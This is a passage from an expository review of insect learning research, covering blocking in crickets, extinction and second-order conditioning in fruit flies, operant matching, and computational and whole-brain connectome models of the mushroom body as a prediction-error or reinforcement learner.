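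Researchers don't yet know whether the dopamine that accompanies movement teaches the fly anything. They could test this by using light to activate one neutral set of Kenyon cells whenever a fly tracked vinegar and a different set whenever it wandered, without ever giving it food. If the fly later preferred activation of the first set, tracking may have worked as a reward, although the vinegar's own appeal could also explain the preference. Repeating the experiment with flies that could smell the vinegar but couldn't walk would help separate these explanations.

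## Behavioural tests of whether insects learn from prediction errors

Suppose a fly that has learned to expect sugar with octanol gets the two together again. If it learns from the reward itself, this sugar should change its connections about as much as the first sugar did. If it learns from prediction errors, the sugar should change them very little, because the fly already expected it. Either way, the fly would come to prefer octanol in the standard experiment. To tell the two kinds of learning apart, researchers have to give an insect a reward it already expects, or leave out one it expects, and see what it learns.

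Recordings of dopamine neurons can't settle this on their own, because they show what the neurons respond to, not what the animal learns from.

### Blocking in crickets

The best-known test comes from Leon Kamin's work with rats. Kamin first taught rats that one cue, such as a tone, predicted a shock. He then gave them the tone and a light together, followed by the same shock. The rats learned little about the light, even though the shock always followed it. The tone had blocked learning about the light, which suggests that the rats learned from the shock only when it surprised them.

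Terao, Matsumoto and Mizunami (2015), in *Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning*, found the same effect in crickets. They kept the crickets without water for four days, then showed each one a visual pattern for three seconds and gave it a drop of water. After four of these pairings and a half-hour break, the crickets got four more with the pattern and a peppermint smell together. Half an hour later, they could explore a peppermint source and a vanilla source.

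These crickets didn't prefer peppermint significantly more than they had before training (p = 0.077). A control group had received just as many patterns and drops of water in the first phase, but at separate times, so the pattern didn't predict water. The control crickets learned to prefer peppermint, and the difference between the groups was clear (p = 0.0011). The first group may still have learned a little, since 0.077 isn't far from the usual threshold of 0.05. Blocking also occurred when the stimuli were swapped, with a single pairing of peppermint and water stopping crickets from later learning about the pattern.

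Blocking might also occur because a cricket stops paying attention to the added smell once it finds that the smell predicts nothing new. In that case, the cricket should still learn something from the first trial with both cues, before it has found this out. Terao and colleagues therefore gave some crickets only one combined trial. Crickets with no earlier training learned about the peppermint smell from it, but those that already associated the pattern with water didn't. The trained crickets also seemed to notice the smell, since they extended their palps (small feelers near the mouth) towards it about as often as controls did.

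Crickets might instead learn about both cues, with the two memories competing when the cricket has to choose. To rule this out, the team used only one cue. They injected crickets with a drug that blocks octopamine receptors and paired peppermint with water four times. The next day, after the drug had worn off, the crickets got one more pairing and still showed no significant preference for peppermint. Control crickets, which had been given the drug but received the smell and water at separate times, did learn from that one pairing.

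Terao and colleagues call this "auto-blocking". They think the drug stopped the crickets from learning to approach peppermint but not from learning to expect water after it, so the next day's water didn't surprise them. The result is hard to explain without something like a prediction. But they inferred the prediction from the crickets' failure to learn rather than observing it in the brain, so pairing the smell with water under the drug might have had some other lasting effect.

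Blocking also occurs with punishment. *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning* (Terao and Mizunami, 2017) describes crickets that got eight pairings of a pattern with very salty water, then two with a smell added. They didn't learn to avoid the smell. Auto-blocking occurred too, but with a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, not octopamine receptors. Crickets therefore seem to learn from prediction errors about both rewards and punishments.

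### The missing effect in flies

Blocking has been much harder to find in flies. Brembs and Heisenberg (2001), in *Conditioning with Compound Stimuli in Drosophila melanogaster in the Flight Simulator*, trained flies with patterns and colours together, using an apparatus in which a fly chooses its flight direction relative to patterns on the surrounding wall. The flies learned equally well about both, even when earlier training had made one of them a good predictor. According to Terao and colleagues, a later attempt with flies also failed to find blocking, and early reports of it in honeybees haven't held up well.

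When Brembs and Heisenberg presented a pattern and a colour together without reinforcement, and then trained the flies on one of them, the flies' response to the other also changed. The flies could therefore link the two kinds of cue, so the absence of blocking isn't simply a failure to combine them.

Terao and colleagues suggest that the right procedure might still reveal blocking in these insects. One difference is that the crickets were trained with a smell and a pattern, while Brembs and Heisenberg's flies were trained with two visual cues. If the two visual cues share Kenyon cells, learning about one would spread to the other, which could hide blocking. Repeating the cricket experiment in flies, with a smell and a colour, would be a fairer comparison.

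A failure to find blocking doesn't rule out learning from prediction errors, because an error-driven circuit will show blocking only if it adds up the predictions from all the cues present. The fly results are therefore weak evidence that flies don't learn from prediction errors, though the cricket results are good evidence that crickets do.

### When the shock doesn't come

Researchers can also test whether insects learn from prediction errors, rather than only from rewards or punishments, by leaving out an expected outcome. When flies trained to associate an odour with shock smell it without being shocked, they gradually stop avoiding it, which is called extinction. A fly that learned only from shocks would learn nothing from these trials. Extinction could mean that the old memory fades, or that the fly forms a new one that opposes it.

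Felsenberg, Jacob and colleagues (2018), in *Integration of Parallel Opposing Memories Underlies Memory Extinction*, trained flies by pairing an odour with 90-volt shocks. Half an hour later, they presented the odour again without shocks, then tested the flies after another half-hour. Two presentations 15 minutes apart reduced avoidance, as did five presentations a minute apart. Two presentations a minute apart did not, and neither did presenting the other odour in the experiment.

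The researchers then silenced PAM dopamine neurons, which mostly signal reward, while presenting the odour without shocks. The flies kept avoiding the odour as strongly as if they had never smelled it without a shock. Silencing the PPL1 neurons that flies need to learn about shocks made no difference. The missing shock therefore seems to affect the fly much as a reward would.

Calcium imaging showed that the original memory survived extinction. Shock training had reduced the response of MVP2, an output neuron that promotes approach, to the trained odour, and the response stayed reduced after extinction. Extinction also reduced the response of M6, one of the output neurons that promote avoidance, as training with sugar would. As a hypothetical example, if the drives to approach and avoid both start at 10, shock might cut the drive to approach to 6, and extinction might then cut the drive to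 avoid to 6. The fly would be indifferent to the odour again because the two drives are equal, although neither has returned to 10.

The wiring suggests how this happens. MVP2 normally inhibits M6, so when shock training weakens MVP2's response to the odour, M6 becomes more active. M6 in turn excites PAM neurons in the γ5 compartment, and the dopamine they release weakens the odour's connections to M6. If this is right, smelling the odour after training may be enough to activate these reward neurons, though a real shock normally outweighs their effect. No neuron would have to detect that a shock is missing, and the fly would correct its prediction without calculating the difference between the shock it expected and the one it got.

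Reward memories work in a similar way. In *Re-evaluation of learned information in Drosophila*, Felsenberg, Barnstedt and colleagues (2017) found that reminding flies of an odour they had learned to associate with reward could lead either to extinction or to reconsolidation, in which the fly stabilises the memory again. Extinction of a reward memory requires punishment neurons from the PPL1 cluster. In *Dopaminergic mechanism underlying reward-encoding of punishment omission during reversal learning in Drosophila*, McCurdy, Sareen and colleagues (2021) found that omitting an expected punishment activates reward dopamine neurons. These results are strong evidence that flies learn when an expected outcome fails to occur. They are weaker evidence on whether flies would stop learning from a reward they fully expected.

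### Sugar mixed with insect repellent

Flies can also form opposing memories of a single meal. Das, Klappenbach and colleagues (2014), in *Drosophila Learn Opposing Components of a Compound Food Stimulus*, gave hungry flies an odour together with sugar containing DEET, a common insect repellent that tastes bitter to them. Flies trained with 0.4% DEET in a mixture of sugars avoided the odour immediately after training but stopped avoiding it within 15 minutes. Flies trained with a stronger sucrose solution and a little more DEET avoided the odour at first but approached it half an hour later.

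One explanation is that the flies form two memories, and the bad one fades faster. To test this, the researchers used 0.3% DEET in strong sucrose, a mixture that left flies with no immediate preference. Silencing reward dopamine neurons during training made flies avoid the odour, while silencing PPL1-γ1pedc, the punishment neuron, made them approach it. Flies that showed no preference had therefore still learned about both the sugar and the DEET.

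This is a problem for the simplest version of reinforcement learning, in which the whole animal has one prediction error. If sugar were worth +3 and this amount of DEET −3, the total would be zero, which is what the fly expected before training, so it would learn nothing. Flies seem instead to have at least two value estimates, one for good outcomes and one for bad. Each might still be learned from its own prediction errors, which this experiment didn't test.

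The researchers also compared DEET with shock by pairing one odour with each. Flies avoided the DEET odour more when the shock was 30 or 60 volts, and the shock odour more when it was 80 or 90 volts. At 70 volts they avoided the two odours about equally, even when the researchers silenced PPL1-γ1pedc. This suggests that the neuron contributes similarly to learning about both punishments, which fits the earlier evidence for a general punishment signal.

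### A smell that works as a reward

In second-order conditioning, a cue that an animal has already learned about takes the place of the reward. In *Hierarchical architecture of dopaminergic circuits enables second-order conditioning in Drosophila* (2023), Yamada, Bushey and colleagues first gave flies the odour methylcyclohexanol with sugar for five minutes. The next day, the flies smelled a new odour for 20 seconds and then methylcyclohexanol for 10 seconds, without any sugar. After five rounds, they preferred the new odour to another that they had smelled without methylcyclohexanol, which showed that methylcyclohexanol had worked as a reward.

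Temporal-difference learning predicts this effect. When a smell that predicts sugar arrives unexpectedly, the fly's situation is better than it expected, even though it hasn't tasted anything yet. The monkeys' dopamine neurons shifted their response in the same way, from the juice to the light that predicted it.

Yamada and colleagues found a likely pathway for second-order learning in the fly. The memory of the first smell, held in the α1 compartment, affects a neuron called SMP108, which responds more strongly to a smell after reward learning. Activating SMP108 releases dopamine in several other reward compartments. Flies with SMP108 disabled could still learn that a smell went with sugar, but they were worse at second-order learning.

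When the researchers activated sugar-sensing neurons artificially instead of giving sugar, the second-order memory peaked after three rounds of training and had declined by the ninth. It didn't decline if they also activated those neurons in each round. The decline could be because the flies learned from the missing reward, but Yamada and colleagues also found that the compartments SMP108 acts on tend to form short-lived memories.

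Second-order conditioning doesn't require subtraction, though. A circuit that added the value of a learned smell to the value of any sugar would also produce it. In a more relevant version of the experiment, flies received the familiar smell, then the new one, then activation of their sugar-sensing neurons. They learned less about the new smell than they otherwise would have. This looks like blocking, since the familiar smell already predicted the reward. But Yamada and colleagues take it as evidence that the order of the cues matters, and the familiar smell might have interfered with learning in some other way.

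Fly larvae may not be capable of second-order conditioning. *Cognitive limits of larval Drosophila* reports no evidence of it, but notes that a different procedure might reveal it.

### Dividing choices between two smells

The best evidence that flies use a reward expectation comes from an experiment in which each fly made hundreds of choices. In *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (2023) put single flies in a Y-shaped arena with clean air in one arm and a different smell in each of the others. If a fly reached the end of a rewarded arm, a half-second pulse of red light activated its sugar-sensing neurons, which rewarded the fly without filling it up. The smells then moved to new arms and the fly chose again.

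On each trial, a reward could become available with either smell, and it stayed available until the fly collected it. So the longer a fly ignored a smell, the more likely a reward was waiting there. The reward probabilities changed every 80 trials, and the 18 flies adjusted their choices each time. They roughly followed the matching law, under which an animal divides its choices between options in proportion to the rewards it has received from each. Janelia Research Campus' *Fruit flies offer clues to how brains make reward-based decisions* (2023) gives the example of a fly that chooses one smell 80% of the time because that smell provides 80% of its rewards.

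Suppose such a fly makes 100 choices and collects 50 rewards, 40 from octanol and 10 from methylcyclohexanol. If it matches perfectly, it has chosen octanol 80 times and methylcyclohexanol 20 times. Each smell has then been rewarded half the time (40/80 and 10/20), so neither is the better choice. The 80:20 split describes the rewards the fly collected, which can differ from the chances the experimenters set because what a fly collects depends on what it chooses.

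Matching points to an expectation because rewards with a fixed effect would not produce it. If each reward weakened the chosen smell's drive to avoidance by the same amount, octanol would become attractive faster, but methylcyclohexanol would catch up, because nothing would make either smell less attractive. Eventually both would be as attractive as possible, and the fly would choose them equally often, however different their rewards.

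Now suppose the fly learns from the reward minus its average recent reward. At first it chooses the two smells equally often and is rewarded on 60% of its octanol choices and 30% of its methylcyclohexanol choices, an average of 45%. Octanol becomes more attractive because its reward rate is above this average, and methylcyclohexanol becomes less attractive because its rate is below it. But as the fly chooses octanol more often, it finds fewer rewards waiting there and more waiting with methylcyclohexanol. Its preference stops shifting when it reaches matching, where choosing either smell is equally likely to bring a reward.

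The flies' choices depended on many past trials and took 15 to 20 trials to settle after the chances of reward changed. A much simpler strategy, staying with a smell after a reward and switching after a miss, didn't fit this behaviour well.

The researchers then tried to remove the effect of expectation by activating dopamine neurons directly. If these neurons normally signal the reward minus what the fly expects, direct activation should produce the same signal however much reward the fly expects. When the two smells had 80% and 20% chances of reward, flies rewarded through their sugar-sensing neurons learned to prefer the smell rewarded more often. Flies rewarded through their PAM dopamine neurons showed no significant preference, as the fixed-amount rule predicts. When the chances were 100% and 0%, these flies did prefer the rewarded smell, but their preference levelled off near 75%. The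 same rule predicts this level because a fly using it learns to accept the rewarded smell but never learns to reject the other one.

In a different arena, activating the PAM neurons taught flies about as well as activating the sugar-sensing neurons did, which is evidence against the possibility that the PAM activation was too weak. The 80:20 comparison was small, with six flies in one group and eight in the other, although a longer test with 26 PAM-activated flies also showed much weaker matching. The rule without an expectation also fitted some of the flies rewarded through their sugar-sensing neurons better, and these flies tended to match less closely. Rajagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that matching can arise in other ways, even without changes in connections. Still, their evidence is stronger than that from the other tests in flies, because the expectation-based rule predicted both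 the matching and how it would break down.

The fly's expectation of reward may differ from the monkey's. Rajagopalan and colleagues suggest that feedback from the output neurons could carry this expectation to the dopamine neurons, but only while the smell is present. If so, the fly's dopamine neurons might not show a well-timed drop in activity when a reward fails to arrive, and researchers looking for that drop could miss the expectation.

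### Expecting something good, or expecting sugar

These tests do not show whether an insect expects a specific reward or punishment, or just something good or bad. In the matching experiment, the only reward was activation of the same sugar-sensing neurons, so the fly only needed to track how often it came. In the blocking experiments, crickets got water both before and after the new cue was added. The water would not surprise a cricket that expected water, or one that just expected something equally good. Extinction has the same limitation, because a missing shock is better than expected whether the fly expected a shock or just something bad.

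In second-order conditioning, the fly may associate the second smell with something good in general rather than with a particular reward. Yamada and colleagues suggest this because the compartments that learn about that smell also respond to water and vinegar. They also cite a study in which pigeons responded differently to first-order cues for food and for water, but responded similarly to second-order cues for either.

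A modified blocking experiment could test whether crickets predict a particular reward or only its value. A hungry and thirsty cricket would first learn that a pattern meant water. It would then get the pattern and peppermint together, followed by food that it valued exactly as much as the water. A cricket that predicted only value would not be surprised by the food and should learn little about peppermint, whereas one that expected water would be surprised and might learn more. Matching the two rewards would take some work, but Das and colleagues did something similar when they balanced DEET against a 70-volt shock. Mizunami approached the same question differently, by testing crickets that drank their fill before smelling the trained odour.

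*Re-exposure to reward re-evaluates related memories* (Warnecke, Schweizer and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest result so far in flies. Three hours after flies had learned to associate an odour with sucrose, the researchers gave them sucrose for five minutes without the odour. The flies later approached the odour less. Ordinary fly food and the non-nutritious sugar arabinose didn't have this effect. If the flies had learned to associate two odours with sucrose, they approached both less. Their memories therefore seem to be linked to sucrose in particular.

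But sucrose reduced the flies' approach to the odour only when they ate it in the vials they lived in, not in the maze's training tubes. Silencing the PAM neurons while they ate didn't prevent the effect, and the change that training had made in the output neurons was still there afterwards, so Warnecke and colleagues don't yet know how the effect works. The experiment also showed only that tasting sucrose can affect a fly's memories of odours. It didn't test whether an odour can bring back something about sucrose, which a fly would need in order to expect sucrose.

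## Computer models of the mushroom body as a reinforcement learner

In several experiments, flies and crickets behave as if they compare the reward they get with the reward they expected. Researchers build computer models of the mushroom body to find out whether its wiring could support this comparison, and what else would have to be true of the circuit if it did. The models describe each neuron with a few equations and use a learning rule to specify how pairing a smell with sugar or shock changes the connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons.

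### The delta rule

Models that use prediction errors usually start from the delta rule. If V is the reward that a cue predicts and r is the reward that arrives, each trial changes V as follows:

new V = V + α(r − V)

The part in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate, α, is the fraction of the error, between 0 and 1, that the learner corrects in each update. Suppose a drop of sugar is worth 8, α is 0.5, and octanol starts with a predicted value of 0.

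| Trial | Prediction before | Error | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 7.5 |

The sugar is the same each time, but it changes the prediction less on each trial. If the sugar were missing on a fifth trial, the error would be −7.5 and the prediction would fall to 3.75.

When two cues appear together, the usual version of the rule compares the reward with the sum of their predictions. Suppose a coloured light now accompanies the octanol. The octanol predicts 7.5 and the light predicts 0, so a reward of 8 leaves an error of 0.5, and each cue gains 0.25. For a fly that had met neither cue before, the error would be 8 and each cue would gain 4. Earlier training with octanol has blocked nearly all learning about the light, as happened with crickets. If each cue had its own error, the light would gain 4 in both flies and there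 would be no blocking.

### Building the error from feedback

The delta rule requires a subtraction, and it isn't obvious where the fly's brain would do one. Bennett, Philippides and Nowotny (2021), in *Learning with reinforcement prediction errors*, propose that the output neurons send the prediction back to the dopamine neurons. Their model reduces the mushroom body to two output units, one for approach and one for avoidance, and two dopamine units, one for reward and one for punishment. Each cue activates its own Kenyon cells. The model's prediction for a cue is the activity of the approach unit minus that of the avoidance unit.

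Each dopamine unit adds up three inputs. The reward unit receives a fixed input from the Kenyon cells, any reward, and feedback from the avoidance unit. The punishment unit receives the same Kenyon cell input, any punishment, and feedback from the approach unit.

As a made-up example, suppose octanol drives both output units at 10 and the Kenyon cells contribute 5 to each dopamine unit. When a sugar reward of 8 arrives, the reward unit's activity is 5 + 8 + 10 = 23 and the punishment unit's is 5 + 0 + 10 = 15. The difference of 8 is the prediction error, because octanol predicted neither reward nor punishment.

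Dopamine from the reward unit then weakens octanol's connections to the avoidance unit. As the avoidance unit responds less, it sends less feedback, so the reward unit responds less to the next drop of sugar. Learning stops when octanol drives the avoidance unit to only 2. The prediction is now 10 − 2 = 8, and both dopamine units are at 15. The error is zero because it is the difference between the two dopamine units' activity, which neither unit fully represents on its own.

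Dopamine only weakens connections in this scheme. With nothing to strengthen them, all the connections eventually reached zero and the model chose at random. Bennett and colleagues therefore added a constant amount of strengthening whenever a cue is present. This offsets the weakening by dopamine when a unit's activity is at its resting level, which is 15 in the example.

This limits how large a reward the model can predict, because octanol's drive to the avoidance unit can't fall below zero. In the example the limit is 10, so the model couldn't learn that a reward of 15 is better than a reward of 12. The reward unit would also keep responding above its resting level to either reward, however often it came. Researchers could look for this persistent response in flies.

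The model also gets extinction partly wrong. When an expected shock doesn't come, the connections that the shock had weakened recover in the model, but in flies they stay weak while a second, opposing memory forms.

Bennett and colleagues therefore built a "mixed-valence" version, in which reward excites one dopamine unit and inhibits the other, and punishment does the reverse. Both output units send feedback to both dopamine units. This version has no limit on its predictions, and a missing shock excites its reward unit, as the fly experiments suggest. But it requires both dopamine units to act on the same connections. Most evidence from adult flies indicates that they act on different ones, with reward neurons acting on the connections onto avoidance output neurons and punishment neurons on the connections onto approach output neurons.

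To test both versions, the team collected 439 behavioural results from 14 earlier studies, in which researchers had silenced or activated neurons at various stages of training and testing. They grouped these into 92 comparisons between flies with an intervention and control flies, then simulated the same interventions. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.68 for the simpler version and 0.65 for the mixed one, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. A correlation of 0.68 accounts for a little under half of the variation between experiments.

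Recordings from dopamine neurons support the model less well. If the model is right, a dopamine neuron's response to sugar or shock should shrink as the fly learns to expect it. Bennett and colleagues knew of only one study, by Dylla and colleagues, that had recorded these neurons in flies throughout repeated pairings of odour and reinforcement. The responses did shrink, but by about as much when the two came 90 seconds apart. Dylla and colleagues concluded that the neurons don't signal prediction errors. Bennett and colleagues consider the evidence insufficient either way, but they acknowledge that the real neurons responded more to the odour after training, while the model's neurons responded less.

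### Why an error-driven fly might not show blocking

Blocking is expected if learning is driven by prediction errors, but experiments with flies have failed to find it. Bennett and colleagues argue that this result does not rule out prediction-error models, because blocking also depends on how the Kenyon cells respond to two cues at once.

Suppose octanol alone activates ten Kenyon cells, and after training each adds 0.8 to the predicted sugar reward, for a total of 8. When a second smell accompanies octanol, inhibition may silence five of these cells, and others may become active. The prediction from octanol then falls to 4, so the sugar is partly surprising again and the fly learns about the second smell.

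The team simulated this by scrambling the Kenyon cell responses during training with the two cues together. With no scrambling, the model showed strong blocking. Blocking weakened as the response to the trained cue became more scrambled, and it disappeared with complete scrambling, even though the model learned from prediction errors throughout.

Scrambling the response to the new cue instead made the model learn about a set of Kenyon cells that didn't respond when the cue later appeared alone, so it seemed to have learned nothing about the cue. An experimenter could mistake this for blocking. The argument therefore weakens the case against prediction errors in flies, but it also means blocking is less conclusive evidence for them than it first appears.

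This kind of interference is more likely between two cues from the same sense. It could help explain why crickets trained with a pattern and a smell showed blocking, while flies trained with two smells or two visual cues did not.

### The incentive circuit

Gkanias, McCurdy and colleagues (2022), in *An incentive circuit for memory dynamics in the mushroom body*, offer a model whose learning rule contains no prediction error. For a connection of strength W between a Kenyon cell and an output neuron, the change at each moment is

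change in W = δ × (k + W − 1)

Here k is the activity of the Kenyon cell, 1 is the connection's resting strength, and δ is the effect of dopamine. δ can be positive or negative because the fly has two kinds of dopamine receptor that push the connection in opposite directions. The table shows what the rule does when δ is 0.5 or −0.5 and k is 1 for an active cell and 0 for a silent one.

| Dopamine effect (δ) | Kenyon cell | Strength before | Strength after | Result |
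|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | active | 1 | 0.5 | Weakens |
| −0.5 | silent | 0.5 | 0.75 | Recovers towards 1 |
| +0.5 | active | 1 | 1.5 | Strengthens |
| +0.5 | silent | 1.5 | 1.75 | Moves further from 1 |

The incentive circuit's rule differs most from the delta rule when the smell and the dopamine come at different times. If the smell comes without dopamine, δ is zero and nothing changes, even if the fly expected sugar. Dopamine without the smell can still change the connections for that smell, so a shock in clean air can erase a recent memory of it or strengthen an old one. Under the delta rule, a shock doesn't affect the value of an absent cue. Experiments in flies favour the incentive circuit on this point, since dopamine can alter the connections of silent Kenyon cells.

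The model has six output neurons and six dopamine neurons, which Gkanias and colleagues match to particular neurons in the fly. One pair of output neurons learns fast and forgets easily, another holds short-term memories, and the third holds long-term ones. Feedback generally prolongs learning in this circuit. For example, the output neuron MVP2 inhibits the punishment neuron PPL1-γ1pedc. After a shock weakens MVP2's response to the odour, MVP2 inhibits the punishment neuron less, so the punishment neuron should respond more strongly to the next shock. A prediction-error neuron should instead respond less.

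When Gkanias and colleagues recorded PPL1-γ1pedc in flies, its response to shock dropped slightly during the experiment. They attribute the drop to the fly's senses adapting to the shock and leave it out of the model. They may be right, but a supporter of the prediction-error theory could explain the same drop as learning.

Other work provides better evidence for feedback that prolongs learning. *Dopamine-mediated interactions between short- and long-term memory dynamics* reports voltage recordings in which weaker inhibition from MVP2 lets the PPL1 neurons that control long-term memory signal an odour's combined innate and learned valence. Because this dopamine signal includes learned valence, it is closer to a prediction than to a prediction error.

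On the 92 comparisons that Bennett and colleagues had assembled, the incentive circuit reached a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the earlier model. The difference is hard to interpret because the incentive circuit has three times as many neurons, and it wasn't always clear which of them corresponded to the neurons in an experiment. In one version of the analysis, Gkanias and colleagues tried every possible match and reported those that gave the highest correlation. In another, they matched neurons by identity.

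When they put a prediction-error rule into the same circuit, its neurons no longer responded like the recorded ones, and its long-term memories became fragile. The simulated flies' behaviour changed much less, and they still preferred rewarded odours and unpunished ones, at least early on. The comparison put the prediction-error rule at some disadvantage, because the circuit lacks the opposing feedback that Bennett and colleagues use to compute prediction errors. But it shows that two quite different rules can produce similar choices.

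The journal *eLife* rejected the first version of the paper by Gkanias and colleagues partly because its learning rule seemed to be a variant of prediction-error learning, according to the published referees' reports. One referee argued that dopamine activity in the model was a weighted sum of the shock and the feedback from output neurons, and that with suitable weights such a sum is a prediction error. In the version that *eLife* later accepted, Gkanias and colleagues agree that their rule could have this effect in a circuit with the right feedback, but they say that their own circuit doesn't contain that feedback. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the feedback connections, and less about what happens at each synapse.

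### An error spread across many neurons

Both of these models assign each dopamine neuron a specific role, which doesn't fit the varied responses recorded in flies. Jiang and Litwin-Kumar therefore left open what the dopamine neurons should signal. They built a network of 200 Kenyon cells, 20 output neurons, 20 dopamine neurons and 60 other neurons that carry feedback, and had a computer search for wiring that would make the network learn well.

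The search, which stands in for evolution and development, repeatedly compared the valence the network gave each smell with the correct one and adjusted the connections among the output, dopamine and feedback neurons to reduce the difference. The researchers then held these connections constant and gave the network new smells. Only the connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons could still change, according to the relative timing of Kenyon cell activity and dopamine.

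The resulting dopamine neurons varied widely. Some responded mainly to rewards or punishments, while many also responded to smells that predicted them. The first principal component of their activity, the combination of neurons that accounted for the most variation, rose for rewards and for smells that predicted reward. It quickly changed sign when an expected reward failed to arrive, much as a prediction error would.

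A population of neurons can signal the prediction error cleanly even if no single neuron does. Suppose one neuron's activity is the prediction error plus the fly's walking speed, and another's is the prediction error minus the walking speed. With an error of 8 and a speed of 3, their activities are 11 and 5. The walking speed cancels out when the two are averaged, leaving the error of 8.

Networks without the feedback could learn that a smell went with sugar, but they couldn't learn extinction or second-order conditioning, both of which require an old memory to guide new learning.

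The researchers did not build the prediction error into the network, so its appearance is some evidence that it is a natural solution for a circuit like this. But it also reflects the task they chose. When they required the network to report whether a smell was new as well as whether it was good, the largest component of dopamine activity signalled novelty. If a fly's mushroom body has many jobs, its dopamine neurons may carry several signals together, with prediction error only one of them.

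### Odour learning in whole-brain models

Two studies from 2026 added learning to models based on the wiring of an entire fly brain. In these models, a smell activates the sensory neurons, whose signals reach the Kenyon cells through the mapped connections, whereas the earlier models assigned a set of Kenyon cells to each smell.

Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, simulated 139,248 neurons and allowed only the 18,674 connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons to change. The model can't receive a shock, so Asis simulated punishment by making the 12 PPL1 neurons fire while the smell was present. After 30 pairings, the average response of the approach-promoting outputs to that smell had fallen from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes per second. The gap between avoidance and approach outputs shifted by 11.05 spikes per second for the punished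 smell, but by only 1.43 for a smell presented without punishment.

The same simulated brain then learned about a second smell. The change was 85.5% as large as in an untrained brain, and the brain kept 88% of what it had learned about the first smell. Asis also connected the model to a simulated body. When the learning rule only weakened connections, the fly learned to slow down near the punished smell but never fully recovered. When the rule also strengthened connections if dopamine came before the smell, the fly learned and unlearned in all four cycles.

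Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used a model of 172,433 neurons that includes the nerve cord. In a simulated body and without any training, the model reached 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas, compared with 18% when its connections were shuffled. The team then weakened the connections from Kenyon cells to certain output neurons whenever the simulated fly received a punishment signal near an odour. The balance between approach and avoidance outputs fell from 1.41 to −0.33, and none of the 20 trained flies reached the odour, though all had done so before training.

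Punishment without the odour lowered the balance almost as much as punishment paired with it, to −0.29. About two thirds of the Kenyon cells fired with or without an odour, so the model could not link the punishment to the odour in particular. When the team reduced one class of connections in the antennal lobe to 15% of their original strength, far fewer Kenyon cells fired without an odour. Punishment paired with the odour then kept all 20 flies away, while punishment alone kept none away.

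Asis had a similar problem in the same part of the brain and had to reverse the effect of 44 neurons there, then multiply the input to the Kenyon cells by eight. In living flies, some of these cells communicate through electrical connections, which the wiring maps leave out. Both studies suggest that the mapped wiring can support separate memories for separate smells, but only after researchers correct for something missing from the map.

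Some of Asis's results also depend on whether the model includes connections of fewer than five synapses. When the model included them, the avoidance outputs changed too, and learning about a second smell no longer weakened the first memory more than a rest of the same length did.

Neither model tests whether the fly computes prediction errors, because the researchers supplied the punishment signal themselves. Asis's model also lacks reward learning, and sugar activated none of its 307 PAM neurons. Another team had reported that sugar activates most of them when the connections are stronger, but Asis couldn't reproduce this. In Minnick and colleagues' model, a hand-written formula converted the balance of outputs into steering, so the model doesn't show how a fly's brain turns valence into movement.

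### Prediction, choice and planning

Calling the mushroom body a reinforcement learner can mean several things, and the models support some of these meanings much better than others. All the models contain a teaching signal for good or bad outcomes and learn something like a value for each smell, which in reinforcement learning is a simple value function.

Choice is a thinner part of the models. Bennett and colleagues turn values into choices with a standard formula, which for two smells is

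chance of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

The number β determines how strongly the choice depends on the difference in value. If β is 0.5, the model chooses a smell worth 4 over a smell worth 0 about 88% of the time. Bennett and colleagues don't simulate any of the movements involved.

These are values of smells, not of actions. A learner with action values could store a high value for turning left and a low one for turning right while surrounded by the same smell. The Bennett model can't, because it has only one value for the smell and a built-in tendency to choose whatever has a high value. If sugar came only after left turns, the smell's value would rise, but the model wouldn't learn to turn left. Jiang and Litwin-Kumar's network can steer a simulated fly towards a rewarded smell, but the computer search had already shaped its steering to reduce the fly's final distance from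 the source. Through dopamine, the network learned only which smell to follow.

Most reinforcement learners also try to maximise reward over time, including rewards that are several steps away. Temporal-difference learning does this by changing the error to

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where γ, a number up to 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose a new smell with no value is followed by octanol, which is worth 7.5, and γ is 0.9. The error is 0 + 6.75 − 0 = 6.75, so the new smell gains value although no sugar has come. Flies do learn from such sequences, and this rule could also explain why Dylla and colleagues found larger dopamine responses to the odour after training. But the Bennett model treats each trial as a single moment, so it can't represent a sequence, and Bennett and colleagues say it isn't clear how the mushroom body could carry out the full rule.

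None of these models can plan, for example by working out a new route to sugar, because they don't represent what an action would lead to. The Bennett model also reduces every outcome to a single number, so sugar worth 8 and water worth 8 would leave it in the same state. We therefore couldn't tell whether the fly expects sugar, even if the model fit its choices perfectly.

Fly dopamine can also be interpreted as the training signal in a supervised learner. In supervised learning, a teacher provides the right answer for each example and the learner adjusts until its answers match. A reinforcement learner gets feedback only on how well its choice turned out, so it has to try other choices to find better ones. Webb describes several supervised models of the mushroom body. In some, the training signal directly activates the correct output neuron for a smell. In another, it strengthens the connections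 to the most active output neuron if that neuron is the correct one and weakens them if it isn't.

The standard fly experiment fits the supervised interpretation rather well. The shock comes whatever the fly does, and the dopamine changes particular connections so that the fly avoids the smell. The fly doesn't have to try both approaching and avoiding to find out which works better. The Bennett model is also consistent with the supervised interpretation, since its learning rules come from minimising a squared error, much like fitting a line to data.

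The supervised interpretation works less well when the fly's choices affect what it receives. In Bennett and colleagues' choice task, the model learns only about the smell it picks, because it gets no feedback on the others. Flies choosing between two smells with uncertain rewards also get feedback only on their choice, and they adjust their choices sensibly, which is a basic kind of reinforcement learning. The mushroom body may therefore learn the value of a smell much as a supervised learner would, while the whole fly uses those values to solve reinforcement learning problems.

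### What a good fit can establish

A model that reproduces the fly's behaviour has a mechanism that could produce that behaviour, but the fly may use a different one. For example, models with different feedback and different learning rules all reached correlations between 0.65 and 0.76 across the 92 comparisons. Most of these comparisons involve silencing or activating neurons that promote approach or avoidance, and any model that gets those roles right will predict the direction of many effects.

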